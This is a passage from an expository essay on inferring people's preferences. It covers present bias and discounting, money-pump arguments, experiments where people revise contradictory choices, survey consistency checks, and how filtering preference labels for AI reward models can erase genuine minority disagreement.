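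The results don't show how often people's preferences have this structure, or how much a developer would gain by allowing for it. Zhang and colleagues' model also scored higher on RewardBench, by 7.4 percentage points with a small base model and 1.3 with a larger one. But RewardBench has only one pair per entry, so the improvement can't have come from predicting cycles in the test.

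## What should be inferred when people want one thing now and another later?

A student who plans to write an essay tomorrow and then puts it off has contradicted herself, even if only the date has changed. Economists attribute many such reversals to present bias, the extra weight people give to the present. Anyone inferring her preferences from her behavior has to decide whether the plan or the delay is the better guide.

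### Discounting and reversed plans

In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, the weight of an outcome falls at a constant rate the further away it is. If u(x₀) is the utility of what happens today, u(x₁) of what happens tomorrow, and so on, a person's total utility is

U = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …

where the discount factor δ is usually a little below 1. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a person doesn't change her mind just because both dates get closer.

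Quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting adds a second factor, β, which applies to everything except the present:

U = u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …]

When β is 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the person has present bias.

Suppose a student is deciding on Monday whether to write her essay on Tuesday, when it will take five hours, or on Wednesday, when it will take six because the library closes early. Each hour of work costs her one unit of utility, β is 0.8 and δ is 1. On Monday both days are in the future, so the costs are 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and she plans to write on Tuesday. On Tuesday the five hours count in full, and 5 is more than 4.8, so she postpones the essay. Someone with exponential discounting and a δ of 0.8 would also write it on Wednesday, but she would have planned on Monday to do so, because impatience alone doesn't reverse plans.

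*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a related formula, hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away might have a weight of 1/(1 + d). A person then values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at only 55. If both payments are 30 days later, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day arrives, the values are again 100 and 55, so she takes the $100.

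### Foresight and commitment

Economists call people naive if they expect to follow their plans and sophisticated if they correctly predict that they won't. A naive student sees no need for a deadline, while a sophisticated one would welcome a penalty for finishing on Wednesday. Any penalty worse than a quarter of an hour's work would keep her to her plan. On Monday she would do up to 48 minutes of extra work right away to get such a deadline, because it would save her an hour of work later in the week.

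A person who demands commitment therefore expects to act against her present wishes, but her demand doesn't show which of her wishes is wiser. A lack of demand is harder to interpret, because she may have no present bias, may have one she doesn't foresee, or may want to stay flexible in case she falls ill.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, had students divide tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. They estimated β at about 0.89 for this work, but at 0.97 in a companion experiment with money. They also offered the students a commitment device that made their earlier decision more likely to count. About 59 percent took it when it was free, but few would pay even 25 cents for it. Students with more present bias were more likely to want it.

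Most people seem to be somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In an online experiment that Cerrone and coauthors published in 2026, participants predicted that they would choose 10 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. They then chose 14 percent fewer, so they had foreseen most but not all of the change.

### How strong is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the experiments asked people to divide money or work between two dates at various rates of exchange. The average β was about 0.95. It was 0.98 for money, not significantly different from 1, and 0.88 for effort.

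Selective reporting probably exaggerates these results a little. Imai and colleagues tried three corrections for it. Two gave estimates of 0.90 and 0.93 for β for effort, but the third gave 0.99, which would leave almost no present bias. Only nine of the studies measured effort, so the average could still change a good deal.

With a mild bias, such as a β of 0.9, the student with the essay would stick to her plan. She would postpone the work only if waiting made it less than about 11 percent longer, and here waiting makes it 20 percent longer. But if the essay took 10 percent longer with each day of delay, a naive student with the same bias would put it off every day, always expecting to write it the next day, and after a week it would take almost twice as long.

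The difference between money and effort supports an old objection to experiments with dated payments. The theory concerns when people enjoy or suffer something, but people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate and spend whenever she likes. Someone whose rent is due today may take the smaller payment at once, however patient she is. Their choices then reflect their access to cash, so neither a β near 1 for money nor a low one shows whether people have present bias.

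*How Soon Is Now?* replies that many experiments pay participants too late to detect present bias. It reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, where researchers used a mobile money system to send payments to participants' phones straight after the session. Participants showed clear present bias, with a β between 0.90 and 0.92, but only when the money came at once and not when it came at the close of the business day. Access to credit can't easily explain why a few hours matter so much, although they might matter to someone who needs the money for the bus fare home.

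Laboratory estimates of present bias may also be too low because experimenters often pick one decision at random to carry out, so participants don't know whether a given choice will have consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. Outside the laboratory, the immediate consequence of giving in to temptation is usually certain. For example, a person who reaches for a cigarette knows that she will get to smoke it.

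### Liking donuts or giving in to them

Someone who smokes every day may enjoy smoking and have no wish to stop, or may regret every cigarette. A learner that assumes people choose what they prefer, apart from random error, will infer in both cases that the person prefers to smoke. Observing more smoking will increase its confidence in that inference but won't help it distinguish the two cases.

Evans and colleagues tried to infer preferences and biases together. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed one shortly afterwards, so a donut can be tempting at the door and disappointing overall. The learner considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are unbiased, naive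 or sophisticated. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

A person's route can reveal more about their preferences than their destination does. In one simulation, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop near the end and goes in. If she had simply wanted a donut, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. A naive person who prefers the cafe, but not by too much, would behave this way. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

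In another test, someone ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. Given these three trips, the learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent said the person preferred the cafe.

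That result shows that the method can overrule a simple count, but it is weak evidence that the method is right. The 54 percent has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The method is also being compared with other people's guesses, because a simulated diner has no real preference to check. When participants didn't know what the diner knew, they often gave other explanations, such as that he had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Someone who likes long walks could also take Beth's route. The learner's inferences therefore depend on which biases its designers allow for and how likely they consider each one.

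### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host could refill the bowl, concluding that the guest loves chips. But the guest may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a social media platform can misread its users in the same way, even if it cares only about their welfare.

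In their model, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control of a user who views one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking self, who gives up W, the value of doing something else, to view it. After each item she remains interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, she wants to leave, but with probability p each item tempts the impulsive self to view another. The expected number of items and the expected net benefit are

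items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula covers the items she views after she would rather have left. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she stays interested for ten items on average. As the platform makes its content more tempting, the results are:

| Chance that an item tempts her (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
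| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises further, she stops visiting. A platform that tracked only the length of visits would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. It also couldn't distinguish longer visits caused by temptation from real progress. If the content held her interest for 14 items without tempting her at all, she would view as many items as in the third row, but her net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

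Tempting content isn't always bad for her. If the items in the second row were also more enjoyable, worth 1.7 each instead of 1.5, her net benefit would be 6, more than with no temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms use data other than engagement to find out what kind of content they have before deciding how far to trust engagement.

The model assumes the user knows how a typical visit will turn out, so she quits when visits stop being worthwhile. A naive user would keep coming back, and her net benefit could fall below zero without any visible sign.

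### A better assistant with lower ratings

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise argues that training chatbots on momentary ratings and comparisons favors instant gratification over people's long-term welfare, including their ability to think for themselves and their relationships with others.

An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how ratings and results can diverge. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs each with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half had to go through a planning stage before the assistant wrote a draft. In this stage, they stated their message, readers and aim, and were then offered choices of analysis and structure. The others used the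 same assistant without this stage.

The planning group's first briefs scored 0.089 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.29 standard deviations. But this group rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. They also took 28 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the others. When everyone wrote the second brief without the planning stage, the planning group still scored 0.07 points higher and took no longer than the others. Three days later, 65 percent of the planning group remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others, although only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey.

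An AI model produced the main scores, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. The raters read 117 of the essays, including ten used to calibrate the model. On the other 107, they found a larger advantage, 0.44 points. But they saw the original formatting, and the planning group's essays had more headings, which may have impressed them. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study.

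A developer who trained the assistant on these helpfulness ratings would probably remove the planning stage. That would be a mistake if users care mainly about quality, but the low ratings may still be reasonable, since someone could reasonably decide that 0.089 points isn't worth almost 12 minutes. The experiment also doesn't test for present bias, because nobody's earlier plan conflicted with a later choice. Participants rated the assistant without knowing how their essay compared with anyone else's, so the low ratings may reflect a lack of information rather than impatience. Showing participants the scores and asking them to rate the assistant again would help to separate these explanations.

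Extra effort doesn't always improve the result. In a writing study reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who got feedback from an objective AI added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for people who got ordinary or flattering feedback, but the final quality did not differ detectably. A developer can't assume that an assistant is good for people just because they find it demanding.

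### The planning self and the acting self

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual ones. Some tests of AI models also favor that self. In a test from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a user asks for advice about two options, one more satisfying now and the other clearly better in the long run. A model counts as fully aligned if it firmly recommends the long-term option, and fully misaligned if it recommends the other with excuses such as "you deserve it". This seems right when the long-term option is clearly better, but the two selves often disagree about whether it is.

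The beta-delta model provides an argument for favoring the planner's preference. On Monday, the student gives Tuesday and Wednesday the same weight, so she compares five hours of work with six. She would have made the same comparison on Sunday, and may well agree with it when she looks back on Thursday. She prefers the six hours only on Tuesday, and only because she gives extra weight to the present day.

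However, on Monday the planner would put off Monday's work too, so the argument from her impartiality supports only her preferences about later days. She also doesn't have to write the essay while she is planning it. People can be too strict with their future selves, and a plan to give up dessert may come from guilt or from underestimating how much they will enjoy it.

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the answer depends on why the preference changed. The earlier preference seems more appropriate if the person gave in to temptation, and the later one if her circumstances changed, for instance through illness or parenthood. If the student wakes up with the flu on Tuesday, an assistant shouldn't hold her to Monday's plan. The distinction is sensible, but a learner that sees only that the essay was late can't tell which of these happened.

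Requests for commitment are more informative than late essays. If a user asks an app to close after half an hour, its developer can tell that she expects to stay too long, and can let her set exceptions in advance. But people who don't foresee their own behavior won't ask, and they are the most likely to keep returning to a platform that leaves them worse off.

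## What makes people's preferences more consistent?

People may stop contradicting themselves because it costs them money, they get more practice, or someone points out the contradiction. Researchers can also make the data consistent by removing or changing the answers that conflict. Any of these can produce a consistent ranking, but it doesn't always match what the person wants.

### Trading against a cycle

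In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor in 1955 choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary, but he prefers C to A because it pays much more. The university has offered him A. The dean charges him $20 each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He prefers each new contract to the one he gives up, but he ends up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

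Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The simplest version fails against someone who knows the dean's plan in advance. Suppose only the last exchange costs money. The professor knows that if he accepts B, he will then pay to get A back. He would rather have C than A and less money, so he takes C, refuses B and loses nothing.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) showed that foresight is not enough against a persistent exploiter. If the dean repeats any offer the professor refuses, up to three offers in all, a professor who reasons backwards will accept all three and pay. But this reasoning requires him to predict that he would still choose rationally after an irrational choice, and having made such a choice may lead him to doubt that. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020)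 proposed a version that avoids this problem.

In the version Gustafsson now relies on, the dean asks for the money first. He offers to settle on A at once for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that too, C. Accepting any offer ends the negotiations, and refusing all three leaves him with A for free. The professor reasons as follows:

- At the last offer, he would take C, because he prefers it to A.
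- At the offer before that, he is therefore really choosing between B and C, and he would take B.
- At the start, he is really choosing between B and paying $20 for A. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays.

The professor could try to avoid this by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how such a resolution might work and rejects them all. When the last offer comes, the professor still prefers C, so keeping his resolution means choosing the contract he likes less. If the resolution stops him from preferring C, he escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show he should do. The professor might also care about keeping resolutions, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about either for its own sake, because a past decision is no reason to stick to a plan and an opportunity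 already lost is a sunk cost.

This last reply seems the weakest because it assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice, which people who value keeping to a plan deny. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that someone could look at the whole sequence of offers before deciding. Doing so wouldn't settle which contract the professor should aim for, since for each one there is another he prefers. But he could still rule out paying $20 for a contract he could keep for free.

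### What people do when they lose money

The money pump assumes that preferences stay the same, but people often change theirs once they start losing. Preference reversals between choosing and pricing allow a similar trick. The woman who chose the safe bet over the long shot priced the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. A trader can sell her the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.50. She has then lost $2.50 and again has no bet.

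In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded for profit against people who chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. These reversals generally disappeared after a few rounds. People who lose money this way can tell that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. They can protect themselves by lowering their price for the long shot, raising their price for the safe bet, or choosing the long shot from then on. Earlier evidence that people mostly overprice long shots suggests lowering that price, but any of the three changes eliminates the trader's profit.

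This remedy also works only for things people can trade. Nobody can make money from a person's contradictory moral judgments or their votes on which chatbot gave the better answer.

### Practice in markets

People often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In 2003, John List tested whether trading experience removes it. At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two pieces of memorabilia at random and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have wanted to swap. About 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23 percent of ordinary visitors did. Frequent traders among the visitors behaved much like the dealers. In 2004, List found a similar pattern with mugs and chocolate bars, which the dealers did not trade for a living, so their experience seemed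 to carry over to other goods.

These results fit the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996. He argued that people's first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and poorly informed, but that with practice, feedback and incentives, their choices come to reflect preferences they had all along. In his account, people later also learn to expect others to choose rationally.

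People who don't mind parting with their possessions may be more likely to become traders. List addressed this objection in 2011 by giving some randomly chosen people extra trading experience, and the endowment effect still shrank. But it's less clear what they learned. In 2010 Engelmann and Hollard required some participants to trade in practice rounds and let others trade only if they wanted to. Afterwards, the endowment effect disappeared only in the group that had been forced to trade. Engelmann and Hollard concluded that people avoid trading partly because they are uncertain about the process, such as whether they will get a bad deal. Practice may therefore remove people's fear of trading without teaching them anything new about how much they like the goods.

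Markets can also influence the values they are supposed to reveal. In 2003 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had people buy and sell lotteries in repeated auctions. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. However, people also moved their bids toward the previous market price, even though they knew the odds and prizes and the price held no information about what a lottery was worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden called this shaping. If one group sees a lottery sell for $4 and another sees the same lottery sell for $6, people in both groups may become consistent, but around different values.

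Shaping can't explain every improvement. In a variation on Grether and Plott's preference reversal experiment, people watched a series of bets play out before making any decisions. This practically eliminated reversals, even though people saw no market prices. Market experience may therefore help mainly by showing people what a 33 percent chance of winning is like. People rarely get such feedback on jobs, surgery or homes because they make these choices only a few times.

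### Showing people their contradictions

Another approach is to show people the contradiction and let them decide what to do about it. Psychologists first tried this with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between two options in a lottery with 100 tickets. The cautious option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The risky one pays $5 million on ten of those tickets and nothing on the other. In one version, both options also pay $1 million on the remaining 89 tickets, so the cautious option guarantees $1 million. In the other, those 89 tickets pay nothing. Many people choose the cautious option in the first version and the risky one in the second.

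This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that tickets with the same prize under both options should not affect the choice. The statistician Leonard Savage, who made the principle part of his theory of rational choice, changed his own preference to fit it and wrote that he had corrected an error.

Slovic and Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They had 29 people make hypothetical choices, gave them an argument for the opposite position, and let them choose again. Violations remained the most common pattern. A much later study repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 complied after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had complied, 33 violated it after reading the argument for Allais's position, so the number of violations went from 60 to 61. People were clearly willing to reconsider,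 but the group would have looked much more consistent if everyone had been given the argument for the principle.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them, while trying not to persuade them either way. For example, the transitivity rule would choose A over C for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. On average, about 85 percent of people selected each of six standard rules, and about 11 percent selected each rule's opposite. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves. They were no better at following the rules they wanted, breaking a rule 30 percent of the time when they had selected it and 24 percent of the time when they had not.

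When people had broken a rule they wanted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule and their choices side by side. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the contradiction. These are the results for four of the rules and for all six together:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
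| The winner among three options also wins in a pair | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Mixing both options with the same lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| A lottery with better chances at every level wins | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call the second rule in the table independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it concerns single choices rather than the odds in Luce's condition. The third is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Overall, people were almost four times as likely to correct their choices as to give up the rule.

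Some people may change their choices to fit any rule they see on a screen, and the opposite rules provide a check on this. People who had selected and broken an opposite rule changed their choices to fit it 20 percent of the time. In a follow-up online experiment on the independence axiom, people were equally willing to change their choices to fit the axiom or its opposite, at 31 percent for each.

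In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data one rule at a time. They found that people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the one about three options. They then repeated the experiment for the three-option rule with 451 people online. The average person corrected 21 percent of violations of the standard rule and 7 percent of violations of its opposite. But 78 percent of people had selected the standard rule and 51 percent its opposite, so at least 29 percent had selected both. This suggests that many online participants didn't fully understand the rules.

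For the other four rules, Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regarded their violations as mistakes. But few people had selected the opposite rules, which left little data for comparison, so this doesn't show that people regarded the violations as correct. Three of the four rules involve mixtures of lotteries or comparisons of whole sets of probabilities, so people may not have understood how they had violated them.

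### Mistakes or deliberate violations?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they would have won with the other option, and chose lotteries where avoiding regret might be a reason to break a rule. For example, one option might be better overall but pay nothing in a case where the other would pay €30. Participants reviewed all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule.

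Herweg and colleagues tested 237 students on four rules of consistent choice, including transitivity. They counted a violation as a mistake if the student corrected it and ended up wanting to follow the rule, and as intentional if the student kept it and ended up not wanting to follow the rule. About 240 violations fit one of these definitions, and 70 percent of them were intentional. Intentional violations also clearly outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

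Part of the difference comes from how each team counted people who changed nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had selected a rule and then broken it, so those who changed nothing still had an unresolved contradiction. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never selected the rule, and counted them as violating it intentionally if they broke it and changed nothing. Some of them probably did reject the rule, but others may have been tired or confused. Fatigue seems to have mattered in at least one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in which people paid $1 if they declined a rule. They left 33 percent of contradictions unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

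The lotteries probably also explain some of the difference. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so a violation was probably a slip. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that gave people a reason to choose in a cycle. It would make sense for people to correct slips but keep choices they had a reason for.

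It may therefore be better to show people their own conflicting choices than to ask them about an abstract rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), using hypothetical decisions about risk. According to Herweg and colleagues, people who saw the same decision presented in two ways revised their answers, on average, toward the independence axiom. This doesn't settle whether the revised choices should carry more authority than the originals.

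### Consistency checks in surveys

Surveys often check for contradictions automatically. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people say how many times as important one thing is as another, on a scale from 1 to 9. If a house buyer says location matters twice as much as size, and size three times as much as a garden, she should also say location matters six times as much as a garden. Saaty's consistency ratio measures how far her answers depart from this pattern.

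With three items, one divides the answer she gives for location against garden by the answer implied by the other two, and takes the cube root, d. The consistency index is then

(d + 1/d − 2) / 2.

Dividing this by 0.58, roughly the average index for random answers, gives the consistency ratio. (With n items, the index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers.) Saaty's usual rule accepts ratios up to 0.10. If the buyer says location matters three times as much as a garden, instead of six, d is the cube root of 3/6, or 0.794. The index is 0.027 and the ratio is 0.05, so her answers pass. Other sets of answers give less sensible results:

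| Location to size | Size to garden | Location to garden | Consistency ratio | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Transitive |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | Transitive |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.101 | Transitive |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1/1.3 | 0.06 | Cyclic |

The third buyer narrowly fails, although her ranking is clear. Her first two answers imply a ratio of 25, but the scale stops at 9, so she can't pass without changing one of them. The fourth buyer has a preference cycle but passes because her preferences are weak. If the software asks people to revise their answers until they pass, it will push the third buyer to change reasonable judgments and leave the fourth buyer's cycle in place.

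Surveys about health care and the environment use simpler checks. Some repeat a question to see whether people give the same answer. Others include a dominated option, such as a treatment that works less well, costs more and has a longer wait than the alternative. Researchers sometimes exclude anyone who fails, but Lancsar and Louviere warned in 2006 that this can remove valid preferences and bias the sample. Someone may choose the more expensive treatment because she suspects that the cheap one has a drawback the survey doesn't mention.

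Repeating a question to screen out careless respondents can exclude more attentive people than careless ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people answer at random, and the other 900 pay attention but make mistakes 10 percent of the time on a difficult question. If they are asked the question twice, half of the random group and 18 percent of the attentive group will contradict themselves. Excluding everyone who does removes 50 careless people and 162 attentive ones, which lowers the share of careless people only from 10 to about 6 percent. An easy question would exclude fewer attentive people, but half of those answering at random would still pass.

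### Repairing preference labels for AI

AI developers can apply similar checks to millions of preference labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of chosen and rejected answers from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked the labels in a smaller set, following detailed guidelines. AI judges then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the team trained a reward model on the judges' labels. Over eight rounds, the team looked for pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong and had the AI judges label them too.

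They then processed the remaining millions of pairs without human help. They kept the original label if it matched the reward model's prediction, and otherwise had AI judges decide again. For another test, they trained a second reward model only on labels that people had checked. A label could pass this test if it matched the second model's prediction and also matched either the AI judges' decision or the first model's prediction. In an experimental version, they also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs from the 14 million they had discarded.

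These repairs improved the results. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial data did not improve the model, but adding filtered pairs did. Including the swapped pairs raised the final model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong, at least by the standards of those tests.

The same procedure could also erase real disagreement. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a brief answer and 30 percent a detailed one, and their labels reflect this accurately. A Bradley-Terry model should score the brief answer about 0.85 higher. But if a reward model has learned that brief answers usually win, it will flag the other 30 percent of labels as errors. If a developer then removes or reverses those labels, the brief answer wins every comparison, and a larger score gap always fits the labels better.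 Halving the weight of the minority's labels distorts the result less, but still makes a 70 percent majority look like 82 percent. Tests that count only how often a model picks the preferred answer won't reveal the problem, because always picking the majority's answer gives the highest score.

### Discarding, averaging, asking again and deliberating

The employer who prefers Ann to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ann shows how each remedy can create consistency that wasn't there. Discarding any one of his three answers leaves a consistent ranking. Ann comes first if the last answer is discarded, Ben if the first is, and Cal if the middle one is, so the choice of which answer to treat as an error determines who gets the job. Discarding an answer is safer when there is independent evidence that it was a mistake, such as a response too quick for the person to have read the question.

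Averaging repeated answers works well for random errors. If someone has a fixed ranking and makes independent mistakes 20 percent of the time, taking the majority of three answers to each question reduces the error rate to about 10 percent and the chance of a cycle among three options from 16 to 9 percent. It doesn't help with the employer, who gives the same answers every time.

Asking people the same question again can separate errors from stable preferences, but only if they don't just repeat the answer they remember. Someone who picked an answer at random and repeats it to appear consistent will seem to have a firm preference. Checking an answer again may also help little without new information. Liu and colleagues tested this when people checked labels for the Skywork data. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the resulting reward model's average score rose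 by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the comparison datasets. When they also had guidelines for each pair and tools such as search engines, the score rose by 3.2 points. The extra information probably helped most with questions of fact, such as whether a piece of code works.

Deliberation gives people a chance to find out why their answers conflict, but the result can depend on which reasons they hear. Reminding the employer that test scores are unreliable will steer him toward Ann, while reminding him that intelligence matters most will steer him toward Cal. A fairer procedure would present both arguments, let him keep all three answers, and include a comparison group that hears no arguments to see how many people change their minds anyway.

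## When is it reasonable for a preference to depend on context?

People who notice that their choices conflict sometimes stand by them because they have a reason for the difference. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely leaves the last one in the basket, though she would take one if there were two. In another example, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed away if the acquaintance had also offered him cocaine.

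Both violate regularity. A second apple makes the guest willing to take the first, and the offer of cocaine makes the man more inclined to stay away. A decoy can have the same effect on shoppers, but few people would call the guest or the man irrational. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without also knowing something about that person's aims, values or norms.

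### Reasons to care about the menu

The guest is following a norm. She declines the apple because she thinks taking the last one would be greedy, not because she dislikes it. Whether it is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

The man learns from the menu, because the offer of cocaine changes his idea of what the visit would be like. Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an older example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant hears that he can have salmon or steak, and orders the salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then remembers that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak, because a place that serves them probably has a good cook.

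Choosing can also matter in itself. Someone who eats nothing when there is food in the house may be fasting, while someone with no food is going hungry. Sen used this example to show that the nature of an act can depend on the options a person turned down.

Only some of these reasons still apply when people already know everything relevant. If a friend had told the diner that the cook was good, he would have ordered steak from either menu. The guest and the person who is fasting have nothing to learn from the alternatives, but the alternatives still matter to them.

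### Redescribing the options

Describing the options in more detail can restore consistency. If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" are different options, the guest can rank taking nothing above the first but below the second. Her ranking then stays the same whatever is in the basket.

Treating an option as different in different contexts can also remove a preference cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay in. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, not cowardly.) These preferences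 form a cycle if staying at home counts as a single option. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two options, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

Unfortunately, this works for every cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for no reason at all. One can split A in two according to the alternative, and the ranking becomes

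A instead of B > B > C > A instead of C.

The employer who preferred Ann to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ann could defend himself by redescribing the options, and so could every student in Tversky's experiments. If anyone may redescribe options without limit, nobody can violate transitivity.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts as such a difference if it really makes staying at home worse, but the mere fact that C was the alternative does not. This rule is awkward for anyone who thinks rationality requires only consistency, because we can't apply it without first deciding which preferences are rational.

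Filipović argues that the rule is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, one has to know whether it is rational for him to care about that feeling, and the rule was supposed to help decide that. If feeling silly counts, other feelings might too. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer.

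The philosopher James Dreier suggested checking redescribed rankings with hypothetical questions. Maurice's redescribed ranking implies that he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. He can never face that choice, but he can imagine it. If he would still pick the mountains, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović objects that Herb could give suitable answers to all such questions and would then count as rational. Filipović proposes giving up redescription and accepting that transitivity is a requirement in only some areas of life.

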